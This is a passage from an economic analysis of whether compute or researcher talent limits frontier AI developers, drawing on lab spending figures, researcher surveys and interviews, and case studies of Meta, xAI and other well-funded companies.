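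Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and such wide ranges, we can't say whether followers experiment less.

The finding that exploration takes most of the money is more reliable, and it implies that good researchers are worth more when they have more exploratory compute to use. If better judgement had let OpenAI's researchers skip a tenth of their exploratory work in 2024 without losing anything useful, the company would have saved about $450 million, nearly as much as it spent on all its final training runs.

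### Compute as a tool for researchers

AI developers pay for chips and staff from the same budget, but researchers need chips to test anything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.90 on R&D compute for each dollar on staff. If it keeps that ratio as it grows, each new employee will cost nearly three times their pay, including compute. If it hires 10% more people without adding chips, compute per person will fall by 9%.

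Developers also use some compute for work that employees used to do. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, was worth more than its monthly staff costs excluding stock. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, adds that the value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Claude runs experiments and prepares training data, and in September it wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code.

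The comparison with staff costs overstates the cost of internal use. Anthropic spent only about 15 cents on serving each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, and stock made up about 70% of its staff costs. If internal use costs as much to run as customers' use, it came to around a twentieth of staff costs, including stock, in April, though internal use has grown a great deal since. The volume of code is also a poor measure of research progress.

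Anthropic's internal use of Claude makes its accounts harder to interpret. When Claude does a programmer's work, Anthropic records the cost as compute. Compute's share of its spending can therefore rise because the company needs more of the kind of work that people do, even if it needs no more experiments.

### What a cost share can reveal

Ho and Whitfill's method of inferring the weights from spending shares works only if a company has already found the best mix of inputs. A company that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on research staff could use another $1 million to buy 1.67% more compute or 2.5% more staff. At the best mix, either purchase would raise research effort by the same amount. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1, the weights must therefore be 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for staff.

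Doubling compute then multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and doubling staff multiplies it by 2^0.4, or 1.32. However, doubling compute costs $60 million, while doubling staff costs $40 million. Spending the $40 million on compute instead would multiply research effort by 1.36, almost the same as doubling staff. The cost share is therefore mainly a measure of how large each input already is, rather than of which one is limiting.

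Stock grants also make staff costs hard to establish. Anthropic grants restricted stock units, which become shares once an employee has worked for a set time and the company has gone public. Because it hadn't yet gone public, it had recorded no cost for these units by the end of June. NDTV Profit reports that if it had gone public on that date, it would have recorded a charge of $2.9 billion, with another $23.7 billion to follow over an average of about two years. The later amount is roughly $11 billion a year, well above the current annual rate for all staff costs.

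For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the choice of staff costs changes the answer considerably:

| What counts as research staff cost | Compute's share | Effect of doubling compute | Effect of doubling staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded staff costs | 65% | 1.57× | 1.27× |
| Half of recorded staff costs, if the other half isn't research | 79% | 1.73× | 1.16× |
| All recorded staff costs plus the $2.9 billion | 50% | 1.41× | 1.42× |

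The last row overstates staff spending if employees earned some of the $2.9 billion before 2026. But a company that appears to spend two-thirds of its research money on compute may actually split it about equally between compute and staff.

American companies generally record a stock award at its value on the day they grant it. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra, so early awards are now worth many times their recorded cost. That cost is a fair guide to what Anthropic was willing to pay when it hired someone, but it greatly understates what a rival would have to offer to hire that person away before their shares vest.

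### Rationed chips and bad guesses

The calculation also fails if a company can't buy as many chips as it wants. Suppose the company in the example would pay twice the current price for more chips, but none are for sale. The chips it already uses are then worth $120 million to it, although it pays only $60 million for them. The true weight on compute is 75%, and doubling compute would raise research effort 1.68-fold instead of 1.52-fold. Another dollar spent on chips at the current price would add twice as much as another dollar spent on staff, so compute is the limiting input, although the company's accounts don't show this.

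Anthropic is at least partly in this position. It stated in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. It pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for comparable compute under its long contracts, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes it as expecting to use more short-term capacity in the near term. Its newest chips therefore cost more than its average chip, and its average spending understates what extra compute is worth to it.

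Anthropic describes a shortage of chips for serving customers, which is different from researchers having to wait for chips. But both groups draw on the same pool, so a chip that a researcher is using can't serve a customer. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it kept about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use. Unless the customers it couldn't serve would have paid far less than existing ones, Anthropic's leaders must think research compute is worth several times its rental price. This choice is better evidence of how much they value compute than the amount Anthropic spends on it.

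Developers' judgement could still be wrong. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in 2026 partly reflect forecasts from early 2025. Its need for so much expensive short-term compute suggests that those forecasts were too low. It has since signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year, which is about ten times Anthropic's annual staff costs at the third-quarter rate. The comparison exaggerates how much more Anthropic values compute than staff, because suppliers demand contracts lasting many years and employees don't. But Anthropic can't cancel many of these contracts, so it will have to pay for the compute even if it has bought too much.

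A company can misjudge the mix for a long time without noticing. If the true weights in the example were reversed, at 40% for compute and 60% for staff, the company would be spending far too much on compute, and another dollar on staff would add 2.25 times as much as another dollar on chips. Yet its research effort would be only 8% below what it could achieve with the same budget. Competitors are unlikely to drive it out of business over a gap that small, and its managers would struggle to distinguish the loss from all the other reasons one model turns out better than another.

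### Very large pay offers

These compute budgets help explain Meta's offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to individual researchers. Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on R&D compute, so a researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth about $120 million a year to the company. The same researcher would be worth only about $2 million a year at Z.ai, which has much less compute. Zuckerberg makes the same argument for high pay.

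Zuckerberg presents compute per researcher as a way to attract the best people, which assumes that they care about having chips to work with as well as about pay. Data on how much pay researchers give up for more compute would be stronger evidence.

Both practices are signs that compute and talent are complements, in the sense that more of one makes the other more valuable. They don't show that the elasticity is below 1, because in the formula Whitfill and Wu use, more chips make an additional researcher more valuable even when the elasticity is 2.58. A company may also bid for a researcher partly to take them from a rival, which can change who leads without advancing the frontier.

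The offers are better evidence of the value of exceptional researchers than of the value of a larger staff. A package of $200 million over four years would pay for about 39 average Anthropic employees over the same period, based on the cost of just over $100,000 a month each that Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Those 39 people would all need chips for their experiments, while one exceptional researcher might get more out of the chips the company already has.

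## What AI researchers and laboratory leaders say limits them

AI researchers may know whether they are waiting for chips or running out of good ideas, which a company's accounts can't show. In mid-2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) is a conference paper on the same survey.

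### The CSET survey

Gelles and colleagues compiled a list of about 31,000 people. Most had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences while working at an American institution, and the rest had technical jobs in industry. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed it, 67% worked at universities and 29% in industry.

| | Talent | Compute | Data |
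|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if the project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive AI progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The respondents ranked talent first when asked about their own projects and compute first when asked about the field's past progress. They expected better algorithms to contribute most over the next decade, and 53% strongly agreed that these would drive progress. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might influence these predictions, since researchers invent the algorithms.

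The budget question comes closest to asking which input is limiting. But 82% of the academics used computers on their own premises, which their universities had often already paid for. Academics who get compute that way will naturally spend a bigger grant on people, even if more compute would help. When Gelles and colleagues asked which resources the government could usefully provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers can use compute for almost anything, while staff hired by someone else may not suit the project.

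Respondents also said how often in the past two years a shortage had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or available researchers. Compute shortages mostly led to revisions, and 76% had revised a project for this reason at least sometimes. Researchers who can't find a colleague with the right skills may have to give up a project, but these answers suggest that they can work around a shortage of compute by training a smaller model, at least when that model still answers the question. A company trying to build the world's best model can't make its final model much smaller without giving up that aim.

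The figures for rejected projects probably understate the effect of limited compute, because people avoid projects that need more compute than they can get. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this would report no rejected projects, even if limited compute had shaped their career.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent less on their most compute-intensive project but reported a similar number of hours on graphics chips (GPUs). They may still have done less computing, since Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. More academics than industry researchers said that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, yet they were not significantly more worried about the future. Most academics also told CSET that compute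 wasn't a major reason to leave for industry.

### Why the survey doesn't settle the frontier question

Respondents who used more compute worried more about not having enough, and they more often named compute as their first priority for a larger budget. If that pattern continues at larger scales, frontier developers should be the most worried. But the survey included too few people working near that scale to confirm this. In one of the main comparisons, the group of heaviest users starts at 50,000 GPU-hours. The smallest cluster that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI might have used for GPT-4.5 would reach that total in 75 minutes.

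Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress towards more general models, but they think this affects only a small minority of researchers. Musser, the lead author of the CSET report, made the same point in an op-ed for The Hill, where he called language models "important but anomalous". If they are anomalous, that is a good reason not to base policy for the whole field on them, but it also means we can't use the survey to determine what limits the few companies that build them.

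The survey is also old. Respondents answered before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before developers began spending heavily on reasoning models. Compute budgets and pay offers have since grown far beyond what most respondents could have had in mind.

### Interviews with laboratory researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

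The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. But small experiments were limited mainly by the time needed to write the code, and one researcher thought fine-tuning was short of talent rather than compute.

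In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if compute and labour have equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 multiplies research effort by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 10 at 0.83 and by 30 at 1. The researchers' estimates seem to imply that the inputs are complements. However, if compute has a weight of two-thirds, an elasticity of 1 gives a factor of only about 10, so the highest estimate would imply that they are substitutes. The researchers were also estimating the speed of all AI progress, including the part that comes from new chips, which extra staff wouldn't accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether compute would hold back automated research as mixed.

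A company deciding whether to hire one excellent researcher may learn more from another of Forethought's questions, about the value of better-designed experiments. Two of the five interviewees thought better design would speed up experimental work by 10% to 15%. Two others thought it would make the work at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-perfect experimental design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". If that is right, Meta overpaid for its star researchers, unless they also had better ideas about what to study.

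*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Compute came up as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. These counts don't show which limit people thought mattered most, and some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve. One scientist at a frontier company said that human time "currently is a very key constraint on progress", and expected automation to remove it.

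Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones. That skill matters more when AI can easily produce ideas and code but experiments remain expensive. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code, so coding time, which limited small experiments in 2024, is probably less of a constraint there now. The company would then need chips to run the extra experiments and people who can choose which ones to run.

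Both sets of interviews have serious weaknesses. Forethought's interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part, and asked about automating research, not about hiring. Neither group asked what 10% more chips or 10% more colleagues would do, which is the comparison companies need to make. Researchers may also notice a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of talent, because they can see experiments waiting in a queue but not the better ones nobody has thought of.

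Another survey, from 2025 and quoted by Slashdot, found that 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. This finding is less relevant than it sounds, because someone can believe that and still expect the company with the most chips to have the best model next year.

### American laboratories

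In spring 2026, frontier laboratories told Albergotti that they might have bought too little compute. Some said they hadn't expected demand to grow so fast, and others said they had failed to secure the power, chips or data-centre leases they now needed. Only a few months earlier, many people had worried that AI companies were building far more than customers would use.

Albergotti doesn't name the laboratories, so we can't check their claims against their spending. He mentions that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work. The shutdown is stronger evidence than a remark to a journalist because OpenAI gave up a product. But we can't tell from it whether researchers or paying customers needed those chips more.

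The laboratories complained that more chips had become slow and expensive to get, but the chips they wanted existed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A laboratory could therefore get more by outbidding other users, as Anthropic did when it rented expensive short-term capacity. Similarly, there are enough star researchers, but most of them work for someone else.

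Laboratory leaders also had reasons to talk about compute shortages. A company that says it can't serve all its customers is telling investors that demand is strong and that it needs more money for data centres. Anthropic's statement in its share filing that compute constrains it deserves more weight than anonymous remarks, because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors there.

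### Chinese laboratories

In January 2026, several leaders of Chinese AI development spoke at a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used the vast majority of its compute to serve customers.

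If he is right, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. For example, if Qwen keeps a fifth of its chips for research and an American rival with ten times as many chips keeps two-thirds, roughly Anthropic's share, the rival has 33 times as much research compute. Sutskever argued that the research gap is narrower for SSI, because its larger competitors use compute to serve customers and SSI has almost no customers.

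Lin also said that when his team didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. He said that having little compute forces a team to design its algorithms and computing systems together, and that "the rich waste GPUs" on training things that turn out to be useless. That may be true, but a company with 33 times as much research compute can waste a lot of it and still have more left for useful work.

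Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), warned at the summit that the gap with American models might be widening. Epoch AI quotes him in a discussion of chip supplies and export controls. In ChinaTalk's translation, though, his reason for caution is that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. His list of China's opportunities included young people who take risks, an environment that gives them time for real innovation, and persistence, but not chips.

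Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought China had a fairly high chance of producing the world's leading AI company within three to five years. He said China would need better chip-making machines if compute became the bottleneck, but he considered people willing to attempt new paradigms more important. In his view, Chinese researchers can master almost any method within months once someone has proved it works, but prefer not to work on problems that may have no solution.

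Press reports made the speakers sound more united than they do in the translation. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic at less than 20%, and that executives named compute and export controls as key hurdles. Business Today (2026) adds that people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views. In the translation, Lin puts the odds at 20%, which he calls very optimistic, and Yao is much more hopeful.

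The speakers had conflicting incentives. *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (Geopolitechs, 2026) reports that Tang had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong. Saying that his industry might be falling further behind was unlikely to help Zhipu's share price, so he probably meant it. But the moderator closed by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI, which would benefit everyone on the panel. Blaming chips also lets the head of a laboratory explain a weaker model without criticising the staff.

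That last incentive exists in both countries. Investors and governments can respond to a shortage of chips with money, whereas a chief executive who admits that the company's researchers choose the wrong experiments will embarrass the company and may drive some of them away. Leaders therefore probably talk about compute more than its importance justifies. The shortage can still be real. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has also complained about access to chips, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major Chinese AI conference, calls compute a real constraint with real workarounds. But the incentive to blame chips makes Yao's remarks more informative, because he put more weight on people's reluctance to take risks.

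## Well-funded developers that fell behind

Meta and xAI tried to take the lead by building some of the world's largest AI data centres, yet in spring 2026 both were still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether this shows that compute alone isn't enough depends on how much of it their researchers actually had.

### Compute owned and compute used

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

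| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 57% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 35% |

The two developers best known for wasting their compute probably had the least of it. Meta has a reputation for having more because of the chips the whole company owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, and Google owned about 5 million. Meta's lab was using the equivalent of about 43% of Meta's chips, and DeepMind about 32% of Google's.

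Many of Meta's other chips ran the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Third-party estimates put the split between recommenders and frontier AI at roughly even in mid-2025, before Meta moved more of its compute to the laboratory. Epoch AI's ranges are wide because neither Meta nor Google discloses the split. Meta's range overlaps OpenAI's.

### Meta

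Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, in April 2025. Artificial Analysis, in *Muse Spark* (2026), gives Maverick 18 points and Scout 13 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*. A former Meta AI executive denied this at the time, saying "we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Meta had also entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in a popular chatbot ranking, where it did far better than the version people could download.

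A shortage of chips doesn't explain very well why Meta fell behind. Meta announced but never released a third model, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens. A full training run of that size takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4 and about 16 times the corrected figure for DeepSeek-V3.

Meta's late move to reasoning models explains more of why it fell behind. Neither Maverick nor Scout was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had released its first one seven months earlier and DeepSeek had since published a method for making them. Meta had compute it could have used for reasoning training, but had not yet released a product based on that training.

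In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from competitors by offering the large pay packages described earlier and, according to Epoch AI, promising "industry-leading levels of compute".

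Meta got part of a data business in the Scale AI deal, which suggests that it thought its data needed work, although the deal is often described as the price of hiring one man. Even the full price was about a tenth of the $145 billion that Meta said its AI investments could reach in 2026, according to NDTV's *Meta Unveils AI Models 'Wonder', 'Wonder Full' To Rival OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was weaker as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. On a test of real work tasks it was rated 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4 and 1648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

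Some of the rise from 18 to 52 came from Meta adopting reasoning training, since Artificial Analysis had tested the Llama 4 models as non-reasoning models. It's hard to say how much came from better researchers. Noqta, a technology site, reports that Muse Spark took nine months to develop and needed an order of magnitude less compute than Maverick. Meta claimed only that its new recipe could match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute.

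Meta's tenfold gain in the year between the two releases is about what Anson Ho estimates for language models in general, though that is his best guess and his range is very wide. On those figures, the new team stopped Meta from falling further behind on efficiency, and much of the progress Meta made in catching up probably came from reasoning training and extra compute.

Meta then released new models every month or two. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) counts four versions of Muse Spark in five months. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. The table includes xAI's best result from the same period for comparison. Artificial Analysis changed the index during the year, so scores from different dates aren't directly comparable.

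| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta's Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 12 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 (63), Claude Fable 5 (62) |
| 2 September | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 |
| 12 October | Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Its results on individual tests were mixed. It scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 and Astra beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. NDTV reports that Wonder is among the most expensive models on Artificial Analysis' website.

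Two weeks later Meta's position looked worse. Artificial Analysis launched a harder index, 60% of which uses tests with private questions or held-out answers. Such tests are harder to train on, which Meta had been accused of doing with an earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top five places, led by Opus 5.5 at 58, and Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Any Meta model in the ranking therefore scored no more than 50. Wonder Full may be missing from the ranking because Meta offers it only to subscribers of its coding product.

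The frontier moved again in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Epoch AI's index puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2.

Sixteen months after the Scale AI deal, Meta had gone from a model that disappointed nearly everyone to second place on a respected index, though it hasn't taken the lead and may have since lost second place. This is good evidence that money can buy a team capable of catching up, and it counts somewhat against Ryan Greenblatt's belief that AI companies can't hire much better employees by paying more.

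But Meta also bought chips. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes a laboratory that Meta had spent billions "to staff and equip". Muse Spark is a better test of the new hires than Wonder. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called Wonder a "much larger" class of models and that Meta trained it at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

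### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, several of them experienced researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024 the company put 100,000 Nvidia chips into a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and said that building this data centre, Colossus, took 122 days. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Grok 4 briefly had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index.

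This part of the story supports the compute view. A company less than three years old had caught up with OpenAI and Google, and its most unusual feature was how quickly it added chips. It also needed good researchers, but several other start-ups that had them never got as far.

xAI then fell behind. By February 2026, when SpaceX acquired it, half of its twelve founders had left. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark above its Grok 4.20. In May, Second Thoughts described "ongoing departures of key staff" and called xAI too unimportant to use its first data centre.

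That month SpaceX disclosed in a share filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was leasing compute to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI says the lease covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute xAI was using in December.

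If Anthropic got only Colossus 1, it would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent. Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to price Chinese companies' compute. At $3.00, the same money would rent about 570,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic must therefore be paying well above Denain and Wu's range, using a large part of Colossus 2 as well, or some of both.

SpaceX's lease of chips to Anthropic is the best evidence that compute was not xAI's limiting input. Both companies knew the chips' market value, and SpaceX's leaders must have thought $15 billion a year was worth more than anything xAI could do with them. They probably would not have leased the chips out if xAI had good ideas that it needed more compute to pursue.

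The lease has other possible explanations. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want a large, predictable income. It was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so xAI could give up older chips and still expect to have more in total. Anthropic needed the capacity for its customers as well as for research, so the price partly reflects demand for Claude. The lease shows that xAI had little profitable use for the chips in 2026, but it doesn't show why.

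xAI's next two releases make it less likely that the company was simply short of chips. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, a maker of coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, which was 5 points above Grok 4.5, 23 above Grok 4.3 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

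SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the latest gains to a longer supplementary training run, better engineering data, an improved optimiser and examples that Grok 4.5 generated and other models checked. Most of these are improvements in data and methods. The longer run took more compute, but xAI did it while leasing out hundreds of thousands of chips. The recovery also came after half of the founders had left, which counts against the view that progress depends on a few particular people.

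The recovery didn't last long either. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November Musk said Grok 4.8, still in training, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it within two or three months. SpaceX had said in its May filing that Grok 5 was already training on Colossus 2, so that model has taken a long time even with one of the world's largest clusters.

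Musk blamed the delay to Grok 4.8 on data and software, not chips. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that the fine-tuning data had needed "a lot of cleanup". Engineers had also taken extra time to rewrite all the software for reinforcement learning and inference. The data had lacked careful work, and the rewrite was a choice that may or may not pay off. Both are talent problems in the broad sense, though they call for good engineers and data staff more than for someone who might invent the next transformer.

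SpaceX has meanwhile become very good at supplying compute. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft of the filing put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. The figure deserves some caution because it almost certainly excludes the chips and SpaceX removed it before publication. Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* reports that SpaceX's AI unit made a profit in its latest quarter because of its compute leases.

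These leases also make it more expensive for SpaceX to catch up. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports that Musk cut usage limits for Grok Bot, xAI's agent, because serving it cost too much relative to revenue. The article points out that SpaceX could rent the same chips to other laboratories for more. SpaceX now also gives up potential rent on every chip that xAI's researchers use. A company in that position could fall behind even if its researchers could use the chips well, because renting them out is more profitable.

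### Amazon, Microsoft and Apple

Second Thoughts says that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Given Epoch AI's estimate for Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have somewhat more than 5 million H100 equivalents, three times what OpenAI was using. Neither has produced a leading general model, but they don't clearly count as developers that fell behind, because they mostly use their chips to serve other companies and both decided early to back a partner.

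Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Its Project Rainier site in Indiana had about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and much of Anthropic's compute was there. Amazon also makes its own Nova models, launched in December 2024 and promoted largely on price. It has tried to make them useful, but it provided a laboratory's worth of chips to Anthropic. The best explanation for Amazon's lag is that its own laboratory didn't get that compute.

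Microsoft was in a similar but more extreme position. It was OpenAI's main investor, and until October 2025 their agreement barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. In August 2025 it previewed MAI-1, its first large language model built entirely in-house, which it said it trained on about 15,000 H100s. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40,000. Microsoft had far more chips than it used for MAI-1, so the model's modest size was a strategic choice. The company may have become more ambitious since then. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon now give their own frontier teams, but thinks it could be a lot.

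Apple came closer to trying and failing. It announced a set of AI features in 2024, but in March 2025 it postponed the most important one, an improved version of its assistant Siri. That July, the head of its foundation models team left for Meta's better-funded laboratory, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple had also started late and bought far fewer chips than Meta, so we can't tell from its case whether time, chips or talent mattered most.

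Apple also has less reason to lead, since it makes its money from devices that can run other companies' models. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) describes how Apple worked with Meta so that Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model, could run on two Mac Studio computers.

### Whether compute is sufficient

To test whether compute is enough, we need a laboratory that wanted to lead, had about as much compute as the leaders and had time to use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple each fail at least one of these conditions. Meta and xAI wanted to lead, but the table of compute use shows they probably had less compute than OpenAI.

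The difference in compute was too small to explain the results, though. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as xAI. If training compute differed by the same factor, the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated would give OpenAI an advantage of 0.36 in log-odds. On a test where xAI's model scored 50%, OpenAI's would score 59%. That gap could decide which company ranks first, but it can't account for models as weak as Maverick, or for Grok gaining 23 points within a few releases.

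Llama 4 also shows that having far more compute than a competitor doesn't guarantee a better model. Meta planned to use about 16 times as much compute for Behemoth as DeepSeek had used for V3, but didn't end up with a model it wanted to release. OpenAI used even more for GPT-4.5, perhaps 2 to 11 times as much as Meta planned for Behemoth, which might explain why Meta wasn't first but not why it did so badly. xAI was behind too, but it had chips it was willing to rent out, so more chips probably wouldn't have helped it catch up.

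These cases suggest that a developer with ample compute can still fall behind for other reasons, but they do not support the idea that compute is unnecessary. When Meta and xAI returned to the front group, each was operating some of the largest clusters in the world, and Meta waited for a gigawatt data centre before training its largest model.

We also can't infer from the recoveries how much compute is enough. In August and September 2026, Meta and xAI had models within a few points of the best, although they had entered the year with about a half and a third of OpenAI's compute, respectively. Anthropic, which had entered it with about two-thirds, was ahead of all three. A good team seems able to overcome a twofold or threefold disadvantage in compute, at least for a while, but nothing in these cases suggests that it could overcome a 100-fold one.

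### The selection problem

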